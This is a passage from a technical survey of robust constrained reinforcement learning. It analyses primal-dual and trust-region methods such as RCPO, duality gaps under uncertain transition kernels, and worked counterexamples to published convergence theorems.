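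The three-state example refutes the theorem itself. The theorem requires step sizes that grow by a factor of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ per round, which is tenfold for a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the algorithm uses the squared distance and starts from always taking $a_2$, with a first step size of 25. If the inner loop returns $P_1$, the first update switches $s_1$ completely to $a_1$ and leaves $s_2$ unchanged. This policy has a cost of 3.21 under $P_2$, and the next update reverses the choice in both states. The resulting policy has a cost of 3.21 under $P_1$, and the following update restores the previous policy. The algorithm then alternates between these two policies forever, so its best policy remains the initial one, with a cost of 0.505. According to the theorem, the gap should have fallen below 0.405 after about 1,500 rounds.

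The second theorem states that, for s-rectangular sets with an exact inner loop and growing steps, the error falls by a constant factor per round. The coin-toss example refutes it. When the policy always takes one action, the worst-case kernel is the one in which that action leads to the costly state. A large step then moves all the probability to the other action, the worst-case kernel changes, and the next step moves all the probability back. The robust cost from $s_0$ stays at 9 and never approaches 8.18. Adding all mixtures of the two kernels makes the set convex but doesn't prevent this, because the worst case for a deterministic policy is still one of the original two. The failure comes from the step sizes. The example has subgradient dominance, so projected subgradient steps of a suitably small size do approach the coin toss.

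The third theorem covers softmax policies, which store an unrestricted number for each action and turn these numbers into probabilities. It again claims an error of order $1/T$, this time with a small constant step size. The proof replaces the policy's actual history with an imagined run of the same length in which the current worst-case kernel applied from the beginning. The rate for such a run contains a constant that depends on the run's starting point, which can differ in every round, so nothing bounds the constant. In the three-state example, a softmax policy that begins with a 1% chance of $a_1$ in each state drifts towards always taking $a_2$, and its cost approaches 0.505 instead of 0.1.

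The errors do not affect the inner loop, whose gradient steps on the kernel are justified separately for convex rectangular sets. The policy updates also have independent support for (s,a)-rectangular sets, where Li, Lan and Zhao had already proved in 2022 that mirror descent converges to the best policy.

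## The robust primal-dual method and two failures of the Lagrangian

The algorithms in the previous section minimise a single robust cost. A constraint adds a second robust return with its own worst-case kernel, and methods usually add the two together with a multiplier. Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that follows the correct gradient in the same 2022 paper in which they criticised RCPG for following the wrong one. They call it the robust primal-dual method because it alternates between adjusting the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable).

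Below, higher returns are again better. The policy with parameters $\theta$ has robust reward return $F_r(\theta)$ and robust constraint return $F_c(\theta)$, which must be at least $b$. The Lagrangian is $F_r+\lambda(F_c-b)$.

### Alternating steps on the multiplier and the policy

In each round, the program evaluates the current policy in the worst case for each signal and then makes two updates:

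$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{[0,\Lambda]}\big(\lambda_t-\beta_t\,[F_c(\theta_t)-b]-\beta_t\kappa_t\lambda_t\big),$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\Theta}\big(\theta_t+\alpha_t\,[\nabla F_r(\theta_t)+\lambda_{t+1}\nabla F_c(\theta_t)]\big).$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are step sizes, and the projections keep the multiplier between 0 and a cap $\Lambda$ and the parameters within their allowed set $\Theta$. As in RCPG, the multiplier rises when the policy falls short of the threshold. The term with $\kappa_t$ pulls the multiplier towards zero, and $\kappa_t$ shrinks during training. Without this term, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so nothing damps the multiplier's oscillations.

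We start the two-state example from the policy that always takes $a_1$, with a threshold of 1/9, an initial multiplier of 2, step sizes of 0.5 and no damping. The policy's robust constraint return of 2/9 exceeds the threshold by 1/9, so the multiplier falls to 1.94. The correct gradients are −0.397 for the reward and 0.198 for the constraint. With the constraint gradient multiplied by 1.94, their sum is −0.013, so the probability of $a_1$ falls by about 0.006.

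The cap on $\lambda$ comes from a robust form of Slater's condition, which requires that some policy exceed the threshold by at least $\zeta$ under every kernel. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy's Lagrangian is at least $\lambda\zeta$. At $\lambda=0$, no policy has a Lagrangian above $1/(1-\gamma)$. A multiplier above $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ therefore gives a higher maximum over policies than $\lambda=0$ does, so it cannot minimize that maximum. Wang and colleagues use twice this bound, $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$.

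In the two-state example with a threshold of 1/9, $\zeta$ is 1/9 and the cap is 36, far above the multipliers that matter there. A larger cap increases the bound on the number of rounds. The designer also has to know or guess $\zeta$ before training starts.

### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that, after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, at least one round has a policy and multiplier that are stationary to within $2\varepsilon$. They measure stationarity by how far a projected step would move each variable, divided by the step size. The proof assumes that the gradients of the Lagrangian change at a limited rate as the policy and multiplier change.

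Their second result is that the policy violates the constraint by at most $2\varepsilon$ if the next multiplier step from that round would stay below the cap. A shortfall raises the multiplier by an amount proportional to the shortfall, so if the multiplier is below the cap and hardly moves, the shortfall must be small. Once the multiplier is at the cap, the projection cancels this increase, and the multiplier can stay still even when the shortfall is large.

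This can happen with softmax policies, which the theorem allows. Suppose the policy in the two-state example stores the log-odds of $a_1$ and currently takes $a_1$ once in a million visits. Its constraint return is almost zero. The multiplier rises to its cap of 36, but the gradient with respect to the log-odds is still below 0.00001 because the policy hardly ever takes $a_1$. The pair therefore counts as stationary for any tolerance above 0.00001, although the policy falls short of the threshold by almost the full amount. Wang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm always returns a robustly feasible policy, which is more than their result supports. Their listing also returns the policy from the last round, while both results are about the round closest to stationarity.

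Neither result establishes how much reward the policy earns. A small step along the gradient raises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, but a stationary point of the Lagrangian may be far from the best robustly feasible policy.

### Smoothing the worst case for contamination sets

The assumption about gradients fails for the contamination set, in which the next state is arbitrary with probability $R$. The robust value contains the lowest value of any state, $\min_s V(s)$, and has a kink wherever a change of policy makes a different state the lowest. Wang and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth function,

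$$-\frac1k\log\sum_s e^{-kV(s)},\qquad k>0.$$

The state with the lowest value contributes the largest term to the sum. Comparing the sum with this term shows that the smooth function is never above the true minimum and is below it by at most $(\log S)/k$, where $S$ is the number of states. A policy that meets the smoothed constraint therefore also meets the real one. With 100 states and $k=100$, the error in the minimum is at most 0.046. When $R=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this error lowers the values in the Bellman equation by at most 0.041. A larger $k$ reduces the error but makes the gradients change faster near the kinks of the true minimum, so smaller steps are needed.

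The gradient of the smoothed return has two parts, one from runs of the nominal simulator that begin in the usual starting states and one from runs that begin in the lowest-valued states, where the adversary sends the agent. Together they account for the states the agent visits in the worst case.

Wang and colleagues also give a version that learns the values from samples, using a TD update with the smoothed minimum in its target. It needs value estimates accurate to within about $\varepsilon^2$ in every round. By their stated sample complexity for this kind of TD learning, each evaluation takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, so the whole run takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$, which grows by a factor of 256 when $\varepsilon$ is halved.

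### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated MDPs, on an 8-by-8 frozen lake that the agent must cross without falling into a hole, and on a 5-by-5 grid where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The contamination probability was 0.2 or 0.3. They compared their method with a non-robust primal-dual method and what they call the heuristic approach, which combines robust evaluation with an ordinary policy gradient step. After each update, they estimated the policy's robust returns 30 times.

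The non-robust method earned the most reward but broke the constraint in the worst case. Both robust methods met the constraint, and the one with the correct gradient earned more reward than the heuristic one.

These results support the criticism of RCPG on reward, but they show no advantage in safety, since the heuristic method also found robustly feasible policies. The heuristic method was a reconstruction of the idea behind the two 2020 algorithms. The constraint signals in the lake and taxi problems were mostly random numbers between 0 and 1 and did not represent hazards such as a hole in the ice.

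### Why the usual proof of strong duality breaks down

Even an exact solution to the Lagrangian problem is useful only if its value matches that of the constrained problem. The proof that the two values match for a single transition kernel relies on averaging visitation distributions. This step fails if the worst-case distributions do not form a convex set, as in the robust MDP that Wang and colleagues constructed.

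A one-flight problem shows how this can happen. A drone takes off, and the wind carries it to either a ridge or a valley. On the ridge it earns 0.5 units of reward and 0.5 units of charge. In the valley it can earn either 1 unit of reward by delivering a parcel or 1 unit of charge by recharging. The flight then ends, and nothing is discounted.

If the drone always delivers in the valley, the wind that minimizes its reward takes it to the ridge, where it earns 0.5 instead of 1. If it always recharges in the valley, the worst wind takes it to the valley, where it earns nothing. In the average of these two visitation distributions, the drone is on the ridge half the time and recharging in the valley half the time. No policy produces this distribution under its worst wind. If the drone delivers more than half the time when in the valley, the worst wind always takes it to the ridge, and if it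 delivers less than half the time, the worst wind always takes it to the valley. At exactly half, the ridge and the valley give the same expected reward, so the worst wind can lead to either, but the drone then delivers on half of its valley visits instead of always recharging there.

This removes a step from the old proof but doesn't show that a duality gap exists. An explicit example of a gap came only in 2025, when Ma and colleagues presented the two-state MDP used in the sections above.

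### A duality gap in the two-state example

Let $x$ be the probability of taking $a_1$ in $s_0$. The robust returns are

$$F_r=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad F_c=\frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

With a threshold of 1/9, the constraint requires $x\ge 8/17$. The reward return falls as $x$ rises, so the best policy takes $a_1$ with probability 8/17, or about 47%, and earns 1.70.

The Lagrangian gives a different value. For any fixed multiplier, $F_r+\lambda(F_c-\tfrac19)$ either rises throughout, falls throughout, or first falls and then rises as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Its maximum is therefore always at one of the two ends:

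$$x=0:\ \ 2-\frac{\lambda}{9},\qquad\qquad x=1:\ \ \frac{16}{11}+\frac{\lambda}{9}.$$

The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, at $\lambda=27/11$, where both are 19/11, or about 1.727. The duality gap is $19/11-17/10=3/110$, or about 0.027.

| Policy | Robust reward return | Robust constraint return | Lagrangian at $\lambda=27/11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_0$ | 2 | 0 | 1.727 |
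| $a_1$ with probability 8/17 | 1.70 | 0.111 | 1.70 |
| Always $a_1$ | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.727 |

No multiplier makes the best policy a maximiser of the Lagrangian. For multipliers below 27/11, the maximiser is always $a_0$, which earns no constraint return. Above 27/11, it is always $a_1$, which earns twice the required constraint return and gives up 0.25 of the reward. A program that solves the policy problem exactly for each multiplier will therefore jump between these two policies. In the single-kernel drone example from the first section, by contrast, the optimal mixture at least tied with the two extremes.

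The same gap appears in the best reward return as a function of the threshold $b$. For $b$ up to 2/9, the best return is $(2-b)/(1+b)$, which lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The Lagrangian can only reproduce the straight line. Under a single kernel, the best return is concave in $b$, so it can never fall below that line.

The gap in the two-state example arises because a single policy has to produce a visitation distribution for every signal at once. Each signal's worst-case kernel is the same for every policy, so the visitation distributions for that signal form a convex set. The gap therefore does not come from the kind of non-convexity in the ridge-and-valley problem.

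The gap of 0.027 is under 2% of the reward, and no other threshold in this example gives a noticeably larger gap. The gap grows with longer horizons. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold at the midpoint of the feasible range, the best policy's reward is 7.67 and the gap is 0.31, or about 4% of that reward.

### The printed gap of 21/22

The preprint by Ma and colleagues reports a much larger gap, 21/22, at a threshold of 1. This number is wrong because the highest robust constraint return of any policy is 2/9, so no policy is feasible at a threshold of 1 and the gap has no meaning. At this threshold, their formula for the best policy gives $a_1$ a probability of 8.

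The printed number also has the wrong sign. Ma and colleagues subtract the value of the Lagrangian problem from that of the constrained problem, and the result can never be positive because the Lagrangian problem always gives an upper bound. At a threshold of 1/9, the same formulas give −3/110. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2025 still uses a threshold of 1. The formulas are correct for thresholds that some policy can exceed and, unlike the printed number, they support the theorem that a gap can exist.

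### Can a primal-dual method still find the best policy?

Ma and colleagues point out that a duality gap does not rule out convergence to the best policy. The two-state example supports this, because at a multiplier of 2.43 the reward and constraint gradients cancel at $x=8/17$, where the policy meets the threshold exactly. The best policy and this multiplier therefore form a stationary pair, the kind of point that the theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns.

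But at this multiplier, the best policy is the lowest point of the Lagrangian between the two ends, so a policy step taken while the multiplier is fixed leads away from it. With small, equal step sizes and no damping, the policy and the multiplier spiral away from this point. The damping term can keep them at this point if the multiplier moves fast enough compared with the policy. So whether a primal-dual method finds the best policy depends on its step sizes, even in a problem with a single number to choose.

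### Tossing the coin once per episode

A different kind of policy recovers the missing 3/110. Before each episode, the agent tosses a fair coin. It takes $a_0$ throughout the episode on heads and $a_1$ throughout on tails. The policy's robust reward return is the average of 2 and 16/11, which is 19/11, and its robust constraint return is the average of 0 and 2/9, which is 1/9. The policy meets the threshold and attains the value of the Lagrangian problem.

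Under a single kernel, a policy that randomises at every step can always imitate such a coin toss. Here the probability it needs depends on the kernel. The agent must take $a_1$ with probability 8/19 to match the coin toss's reward return under $p=0.25$, but with probability 8/17 to match its constraint return under $p=0.75$. No single probability matches both returns, and a policy that uses 8/19 has a robust constraint return of only 0.1.

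In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) proved that the gap disappears in general if the agent may draw a deterministic policy at random before each episode and keep it until the end. They define the robust return of such a mixture as the weighted average of its members' robust returns. This definition makes the set of achievable pairs of reward and constraint returns convex, so strong duality follows from Slater's condition. Their theorem is compatible with that of Ma and colleagues because the two apply to different sets of policies.

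With this change, the constraint holds only on average over the draws. In the two-state example, half of all episodes have a constraint return of zero, and the agent knows from the first step whether an episode will be one of them. That may be acceptable for a fleet of delivery drones if the constraint concerns the fleet's total energy use, but not if each drone has to get home.

The agent must also store every policy in the mixture, which takes a lot of memory if each is a large neural network. Averaging the action probabilities into one policy does not replace the mixture. In the example, averaging gives $x=0.5$, which is feasible but earns 1.684, less than the best policy without a coin toss.

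Restricting the draw to deterministic policies can reduce the robust reward by far more than the gap it closes. In the ridge-and-valley problem, suppose the robust charge must be at least 0.4. A drone that tosses a coin in the valley gets 0.5 units of both signals on average in either wind, so its robust reward and robust charge are both 0.5. "Always deliver" has a robust reward of 0.5 and a robust charge of 0, while "always recharge" has a robust reward of 0 and a robust charge of 0.5. A mixture of these two policies must use "always recharge" at least 80% of the time to meet the constraint, which leaves a robust reward of at most 0.1.

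This loss arises because Zhang and colleagues' worst case in effect lets the adversary choose the wind after seeing which policy the drone has drawn. Including randomised policies in the draw would remove the loss and keep strong duality, but the algorithm would have to search a larger set.

### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues repeats two steps. It finds the policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, and then adjusts the multiplier with a standard online learning method. The output is an equal mixture of all the policies found so far, and the program stops when its estimate of the duality gap is small enough. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the constraint term of the Lagrangian, which would reward violations. The method needs a plus sign.)

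In a robust problem, finding the best policy at a fixed multiplier is the hardest part. Dynamic programming summarizes the future from each state as a single number and uses these numbers to choose actions. One number is not enough when the reward and the constraint have separate adversaries. If $\lambda=1$, a next state worth 1 in reward and 0 in constraint signal has the same total as one worth 0 in reward and 1 in constraint signal. But the reward's adversary favors the second state, while the constraint's adversary favors the first. The best action in one state thus depends on how the policy divides its future return between the two signals in other states. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of Bellman-style updates, choosing the greedy action state by state cannot solve the problem in general.

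They do find a case that can be solved efficiently. In this case, the uncertainty set is a contamination set, all signals are non-negative, and there is a fail state, such as a crash, where the agent stays forever and receives zero for every signal. The fail state then has the lowest value for both reward and constraint, so both adversaries send the agent there, and each robust return becomes an ordinary return with the smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.05$, this factor is about 0.94, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

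In this case, the Lagrangian again describes an ordinary MDP. There is therefore also no duality gap for policies that randomise at every step, so the drone does not need to choose a policy at random before take-off. Zhang and colleagues stress that only the algorithm should use the shorter horizon. The designer should still set thresholds and test policies with the original discount factor.

### When the two gradients cancel

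Outside such special cases, the remaining option is to maximize the Lagrangian by gradient steps, which can get stuck even when there is no duality gap. The two-state example shows a mild form of this. With the threshold raised to 2/9, the only feasible policy is to always take $a_1$. It earns 16/11, and the Lagrangian problem has the same value, with 2.8 among its optimal multipliers. At $\lambda=2.8$, gradient steps that start from always taking $a_0$ leave the policy unchanged, because the reward gradient of −0.75 outweighs the weighted constraint gradient of 0.70. The Lagrangian of that policy is 1.378, compared with 1.455 for the optimal policy.

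The uncertainty set in this example is (s,a)-rectangular, and gradient steps on either robust return alone would reach that return's maximum. The conditions that restore the guarantee for a single robust return therefore do not restore it for a weighted sum of two.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, proved a stronger version. They minimise costs, so the policy step should lower the Lagrangian $L_\lambda$. For every discount factor they construct a robust constrained MDP with two kernels, a multiplier $\bar\lambda$ and a policy $\bar\pi$ such that $\bar\pi$ is a strict local minimum and yet

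$$L_{\bar\lambda}(\bar\pi)\ \ge\ \min_\pi L_{\bar\lambda}(\pi)+\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the excess is at least 1.69, where the highest possible cost is 10. The agent may start in any state, so the trap is not due to states it never reaches. Changing the threshold shifts the Lagrangian of every policy by the same amount, so the trap exists at every threshold.

Their example uses a multiplier of 1 and compares always taking $a_1$ with always taking $a_2$. For both policies, the first kernel is the worst case for the objective and the second is the worst case for the constraint. Starting from always $a_2$, moving some probability to $a_1$ lowers the objective cost under the first kernel and raises the constraint cost under the second. These effects cancel in the summed gradient, which has the same entry for both actions in every state. Since the action probabilities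 must add up to 1, no small shift between the actions changes the Lagrangian to first order. Yet always taking $a_1$ gives a clearly lower Lagrangian. A small change to the example makes the gradient slightly favour $a_2$, so always taking $a_2$ becomes a strict local minimum that attracts nearby policies.

The trap can also occur at the multiplier that solves the Lagrangian problem, so gradient steps can end at the wrong policy even when strong duality holds. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy with the lowest Lagrangian at $\bar\lambda$, and set the cost limit to the robust constraint cost of $\pi_1$. Then $\pi_1$ is feasible and its Lagrangian equals its robust objective cost. The optimal value of the Lagrangian problem never exceeds the lowest robust objective cost of a feasible policy, so the two are equal and $\bar\lambda$ is an optimal multiplier.

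In the previous section's three-state example, the trap involved two kernels that tied as the worst case for a single cost. Here, the Lagrangian adds gradients from two kernels whenever the signals have different worst cases, even without a tie.

The theorem holds the multiplier fixed, so it does not prove that a method with a moving multiplier gets stuck. In the two-state version, the trapped policy violates the constraint, so the multiplier keeps rising, and the policy starts to move once the multiplier passes 3. In a larger problem, a change of multiplier that frees the policy in one state may trap it in another. The erratum mentioned in the previous section concerns the same paper's own algorithm, a search based on the epigraph form of the problem, and does not affect this theorem.

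Kitamura and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method on randomly generated problems with five constraints. It failed to find a feasible policy when the uncertainty set was a KL ball, and averaging the action probabilities of its past policies failed when the set contained five kernels. With a single kernel, averaging the visitation distributions came close to the best policy, as the classical theory predicts. The experiments show that Lagrangian methods can fail on problems that were not constructed as counterexamples, but they do not separate the effect of a duality gap from that of conflicting gradients.

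Better step sizes or random restarts may help in particular problems, but they cannot help in all. The 2026 hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues for constrained problems with (s,a)-rectangular sets also applies here, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time multiplier method can guarantee near-optimality in general.

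## Robust Constrained Policy Optimization: small policy steps under worst-case dynamics

A multiplier method may pass through many policies that violate the constraint before its multiplier settles. Trust-region methods are designed to keep every policy during training close to satisfying the constraint. They limit how far the policy can move in one update and, within that limit, predict the new policy's returns from data about the current one. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach to uncertain dynamics in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, which introduces an algorithm called Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO).

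### Predicting the effect of a step under one kernel

RCPO extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method for a single known kernel. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts from an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies. The formula uses the advantage $A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$, which measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice in state $s$. The return of a new policy $\pi'$ minus the return of $\pi$ equals the average of $A_\pi$ over the states $\pi'$ visits and the actions it takes there, divided by $1-\gamma$.

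To use this formula, a program would have to know which states the new policy visits before trying it. CPO uses the states that the current policy visits instead. Similar policies visit similar states, so the error is limited:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\Big[\sum_a\pi'(a|s)A_\pi(s,a)-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(s)\Big].$$

Here $D_{TV}(s)$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities at $s$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. Suppose the agent in the two-state example lowers its probability of taking $a_1$ from 90% to 80% in the nominal simulator. The first term gives a predicted gain in reward return of 0.0333. Subtracting the penalty leaves a guaranteed gain of at least 0.0267, and the actual gain is 0.0340.

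An update that maximises the right-hand side can never lower the return. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the penalty is so steep that the steps become very small. CPO therefore drops the penalty and requires only that the average KL divergence between the new and old policies be at most a radius $\delta$. Within this trust region it maximises the predicted reward, subject to the predicted constraint return being at least the threshold $b$. If the current policy is feasible, the reward return can then fall by at most

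$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and the constraint return can fall short of $b$ by at most the same expression with the constraint's own $\epsilon$. With $\delta=0.01$, this is about $13\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.9 and $5{,}600\epsilon$ for 0.995. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, describes these as bounds on "worst-case" violation and degradation. In that phrase, the worst case is the largest possible prediction error under one kernel, not the worst kernel in a set.

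CPO also computes a multiplier, but it does so from scratch at every update, so an outdated value cannot carry over. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, CPO kept the constraint return close to its limit, while a primal-dual method often corrected too much or too little.

### The new policy has its own worst case

The bound compares two policies under the same kernel. It does not apply directly to robust returns, because each policy is evaluated under its own worst-case kernel, $P$ for $\pi$ and $P'$ for $\pi'$. Evaluating both policies under $P$ can give too favourable a result for $\pi'$, which may do worse under another kernel in the set.

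Sun and colleagues get a valid lower bound by evaluating both policies under $P'$ instead. Since $P$ is the worst kernel for $\pi$, the old policy's return under $P'$ is at least its robust return. The gain in robust return, $F(\pi')-F(\pi)$, is therefore at least $J(\pi',P')-J(\pi,P')$. Both terms now use the same kernel, and the bound of Achiam and colleagues gives the robust performance difference lemma:

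$$F(\pi')-F(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi,P'}}\Big[\sum_a\pi'(a|s)A_{\pi,P'}(s,a)-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(s)}\Big].$$

A standard inequality lets the KL term replace $D_{TV}$. In the two-state example, the lemma guarantees that the step from 90% to 80% raises the robust reward return by at least 0.029, and the actual increase is 0.043.

That calculation was easy because $p=0.25$ is the worst case for the reward under every policy in the example. In general, the visitation distribution, the advantages and $\epsilon'$ all depend on $P'$, which depends on the new policy, which is still unknown. Maximising the bound would therefore require finding a new worst-case kernel for every candidate policy and re-evaluating the old policy under it.

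RCPO avoids this by using the current kernel $P$ for the visitation distribution and the advantages. Sun and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that the two policies are close and that robust values change at a limited rate with the policy. They acknowledge that the result "may not necessarily be a lower bound", but show that it matches the change in robust return to first order. This argument assumes that the robust return has a gradient, which can fail where two kernels tie for the worst case.

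The ridge-and-valley problem from the previous section has such a tie when the drone delivers on half of its valley visits. The ridge gives 0.5 units of both reward and charge, and the valley gives 1 unit of one or the other. Suppose 80% of flights begin with a take-off, 10% on the ridge and 10% in the valley. The robust charge must be at least 0.48, and the drone currently delivers on 45% of its valley visits.

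The policy recharges in the valley often enough that the worst wind for charge is the one toward the ridge, and the robust charge is 0.505. The worst wind for reward is the one toward the valley, where delivering is better, so a step with a radius of about 0.023 raises the delivery rate there to 60%. RCPO predicts the new charge under the ridge wind, which carries only 10% of flights to the valley, so the predicted charge falls only to 0.49 and RCPO accepts the step. But at a 60% delivery rate, the valley wind is now the worst for charge, and the actual robust charge is 0.41, well below the threshold. In the next round, RCPO uses the valley wind for the constraint and lowers the delivery rate to 52%, which restores the charge to 0.48.

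A smaller radius would have reduced the violation but not removed its cause, because any step that crosses 50% changes which wind is worst.

### Improve first, then project

The direct analogue of CPO would solve a single problem, maximising the predicted robust reward subject to the predicted robust constraint and the radius. If the current policy violates its constraint, there may be no feasible policy within the radius. CPO then uses a separate recovery step that only improves the constraint. RCPO instead takes its two-step structure from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), a method for a single kernel.

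1. For the current policy, the program finds the worst-case kernel for the reward by gradient steps on the kernel. It runs the policy under that kernel and estimates the advantages. It then finds the policy with the highest predicted reward within the KL radius, ignoring the constraint.
2. The program finds the current policy's worst-case kernel for the constraint and runs the policy there too. Among the policies whose predicted constraint return is at least $b$, it chooses the one closest in KL divergence to the result of the first step.

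When the policy is a table of action probabilities, both steps are convex problems. RCPO computes each signal's visitation distribution and advantages under that signal's own worst-case kernel, so it avoids the mismatches in RCPG and in the method of Mankowitz and colleagues.

The two-state example shows the advantage of projecting instead of adjusting a multiplier. With a threshold of 1/9, no fixed multiplier selects the best policy, which takes $a_1$ 47.06% of the time. If RCPO starts with a 90% probability of $a_1$ and a radius of 0.5, the first improvement step lowers the probability to about 43%, and the projection raises it to 44.9%. This policy's robust constraint return is 0.106, slightly below 1/9, because the linear prediction of the return lies above the true curve. The second round ends at 47.05%, almost exactly the best policy.

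This calculation divides the predicted change in the constraint return by $1-\gamma$, as the exact formula requires. Sun and colleagues include the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in their direct analogue of CPO but omit it from the printed projection step. Without it, the projection from 90% would accept even the policy that always takes $a_0$, whose constraint return is zero. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the printed formula understates the predicted change 200-fold.

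### What the guarantee allows

Sun and colleagues describe their main theorem as a guarantee on reward improvement and constraint violation at each iteration. If the current policy $\pi_k$ is robustly feasible, the next one satisfies

$$F_r(\pi_{k+1})-F_r(\pi_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(2L+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}},$$

$$F_c(\pi_{k+1})\ \ge\ b-\epsilon_P-\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(3L+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

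The terms have the following meanings:

- $\delta$ is the KL radius.
- $M$ is the largest ratio between the current policy's visits to a state under one kernel and under another. In the ridge-and-valley problem it is 9, because 90% of flights reach the valley in one wind and 10% in the other. It is finite if the agent has some chance of starting in every state.
- $L=\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}/(1-\gamma)^2$ limits how fast advantages change with the policy, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.
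- $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_c$ are the largest average advantages of the new policy in any state, for the reward and the constraint, each under the new policy's worst-case kernel.
- $\epsilon_P$ is the error in the worst-case returns that comes from finding the kernels only approximately.

The right-hand side of the first inequality is negative for every positive radius, so the theorem limits how much reward one update can lose but does not guarantee a gain. Its proof uses only the closeness of the new policy to the old one, so the bound would also hold for an update that chose the worst policy within the radius. CPO's bound also permits a loss, but its proof uses the maximisation, and its $\epsilon$ goes to zero as the new policy approaches the old one. RCPO's term with $L$ has no such factor.

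For the step from 90% to 80% in the two-state example, the average KL divergence is 0.033. With this radius, the theorem allows a loss of 7.3, although no policy's return can exceed 2. The lemma guarantees a gain of 0.029 for the same step. Almost all of the theorem's looseness comes from $M$ and $L$, which the proof introduces to remove the unknown kernel $P'$.

Longer horizons make the bound much looser. In their largest experiment, Sun and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.995 and a step size of 0.001. Even with only two actions and $M=1$, the theorem would allow a loss of about 500,000, while rewards between 0 and 1 limit the return to 200. The agent in that experiment has continuous actions, so $|\mathcal{A}|$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

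A second theorem covers a current policy that falls short of the threshold by some amount $u$. It replaces $\delta$ in the violation bound by

$$\delta+u^2\alpha+uM'\sqrt{\alpha/2},$$

where $M'$ is a finite constant and $\alpha$ is large when the constraint return responds only weakly to changes in the policy. The projection must then move the policy further to repair the shortfall, possibly well outside the radius. The printed reward bound leaves out the last of the three terms, although the lemma behind both bounds includes it.

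A better reason to expect improvement is the first-order match. If the current policy has a single worst-case kernel for the reward, the program uses exactly that kernel, and the projection leaves the policy unchanged, then a small enough step in an improving direction raises the robust reward. The theorem does not determine how small the step must be. When the projection does change the policy, it may lower the reward to meet the constraint.

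### Requiring the worst case not to get worse

Another approach is to constrain each update so that the worst case does not get worse. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) does this for perturbed observations, where an attacker slightly changes the state the agent sees. Its method, RaC-Mono, maximises the ordinary return while requiring that the return under the strongest attack not fall from one update to the next. The paper's lower bound on the change in that return uses only states that the current policy visits without an attack. A policy acting on altered observations is equivalent to another policy in the same environment, so the bound of Achiam and colleagues applies. Changed dynamics cannot in general be rewritten as a changed policy, so a bound for them would again depend on the unknown kernel $P'$.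 The same constraint could still be checked directly. After each proposed step, a program with a robust policy evaluator could compute the new policy's robust return and shorten the step if it had fallen. This requires another worst-case evaluation per attempt but does not need $M$ or $L$. It would not ensure a good final policy, since training could still stop at a local optimum. In the paper's experiments, RaC-Mono's lowest return across three kinds of attack on a simulated running robot was 4,670, compared with −89 for the related method WocaR-RL. On a walking robot, however, it reached only 1,603, while WocaR-RL with an added penalty reached 4,444. Andam and colleagues suggest that monotonic improvement alone may be too weak an objective.

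### Large state spaces

When there are too many discrete states for a table of transition probabilities, Sun and colleagues describe the kernel by

$$P_\xi(s'|s,a)\ \propto\ P_0(s'|s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta^\top\phi(s')}{\lambda_{s,a}}\Big),$$

where $\phi(s')$ is a vector of features of the next state, $\eta$ holds one weight per feature and $\lambda_{s,a}$ is a positive number for each state-action pair. The worst distribution in a KL ball has this form too, and neither can add transitions that the simulator lacks. For continuous states, they use a mixture of normal distributions whose means and spreads depend on the state and action.

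The program adjusts these parameters by projected gradient steps. Sun and colleagues assume that the resulting kernel is within $\epsilon_P$ of the true worst case, and they say a large enough neural network makes this possible. But the gradient steps may fail to find the worst-case kernel even if the network can represent it. If the search stops early, the estimated constraint return is too high, and the projection can accept a policy that violates the constraint.

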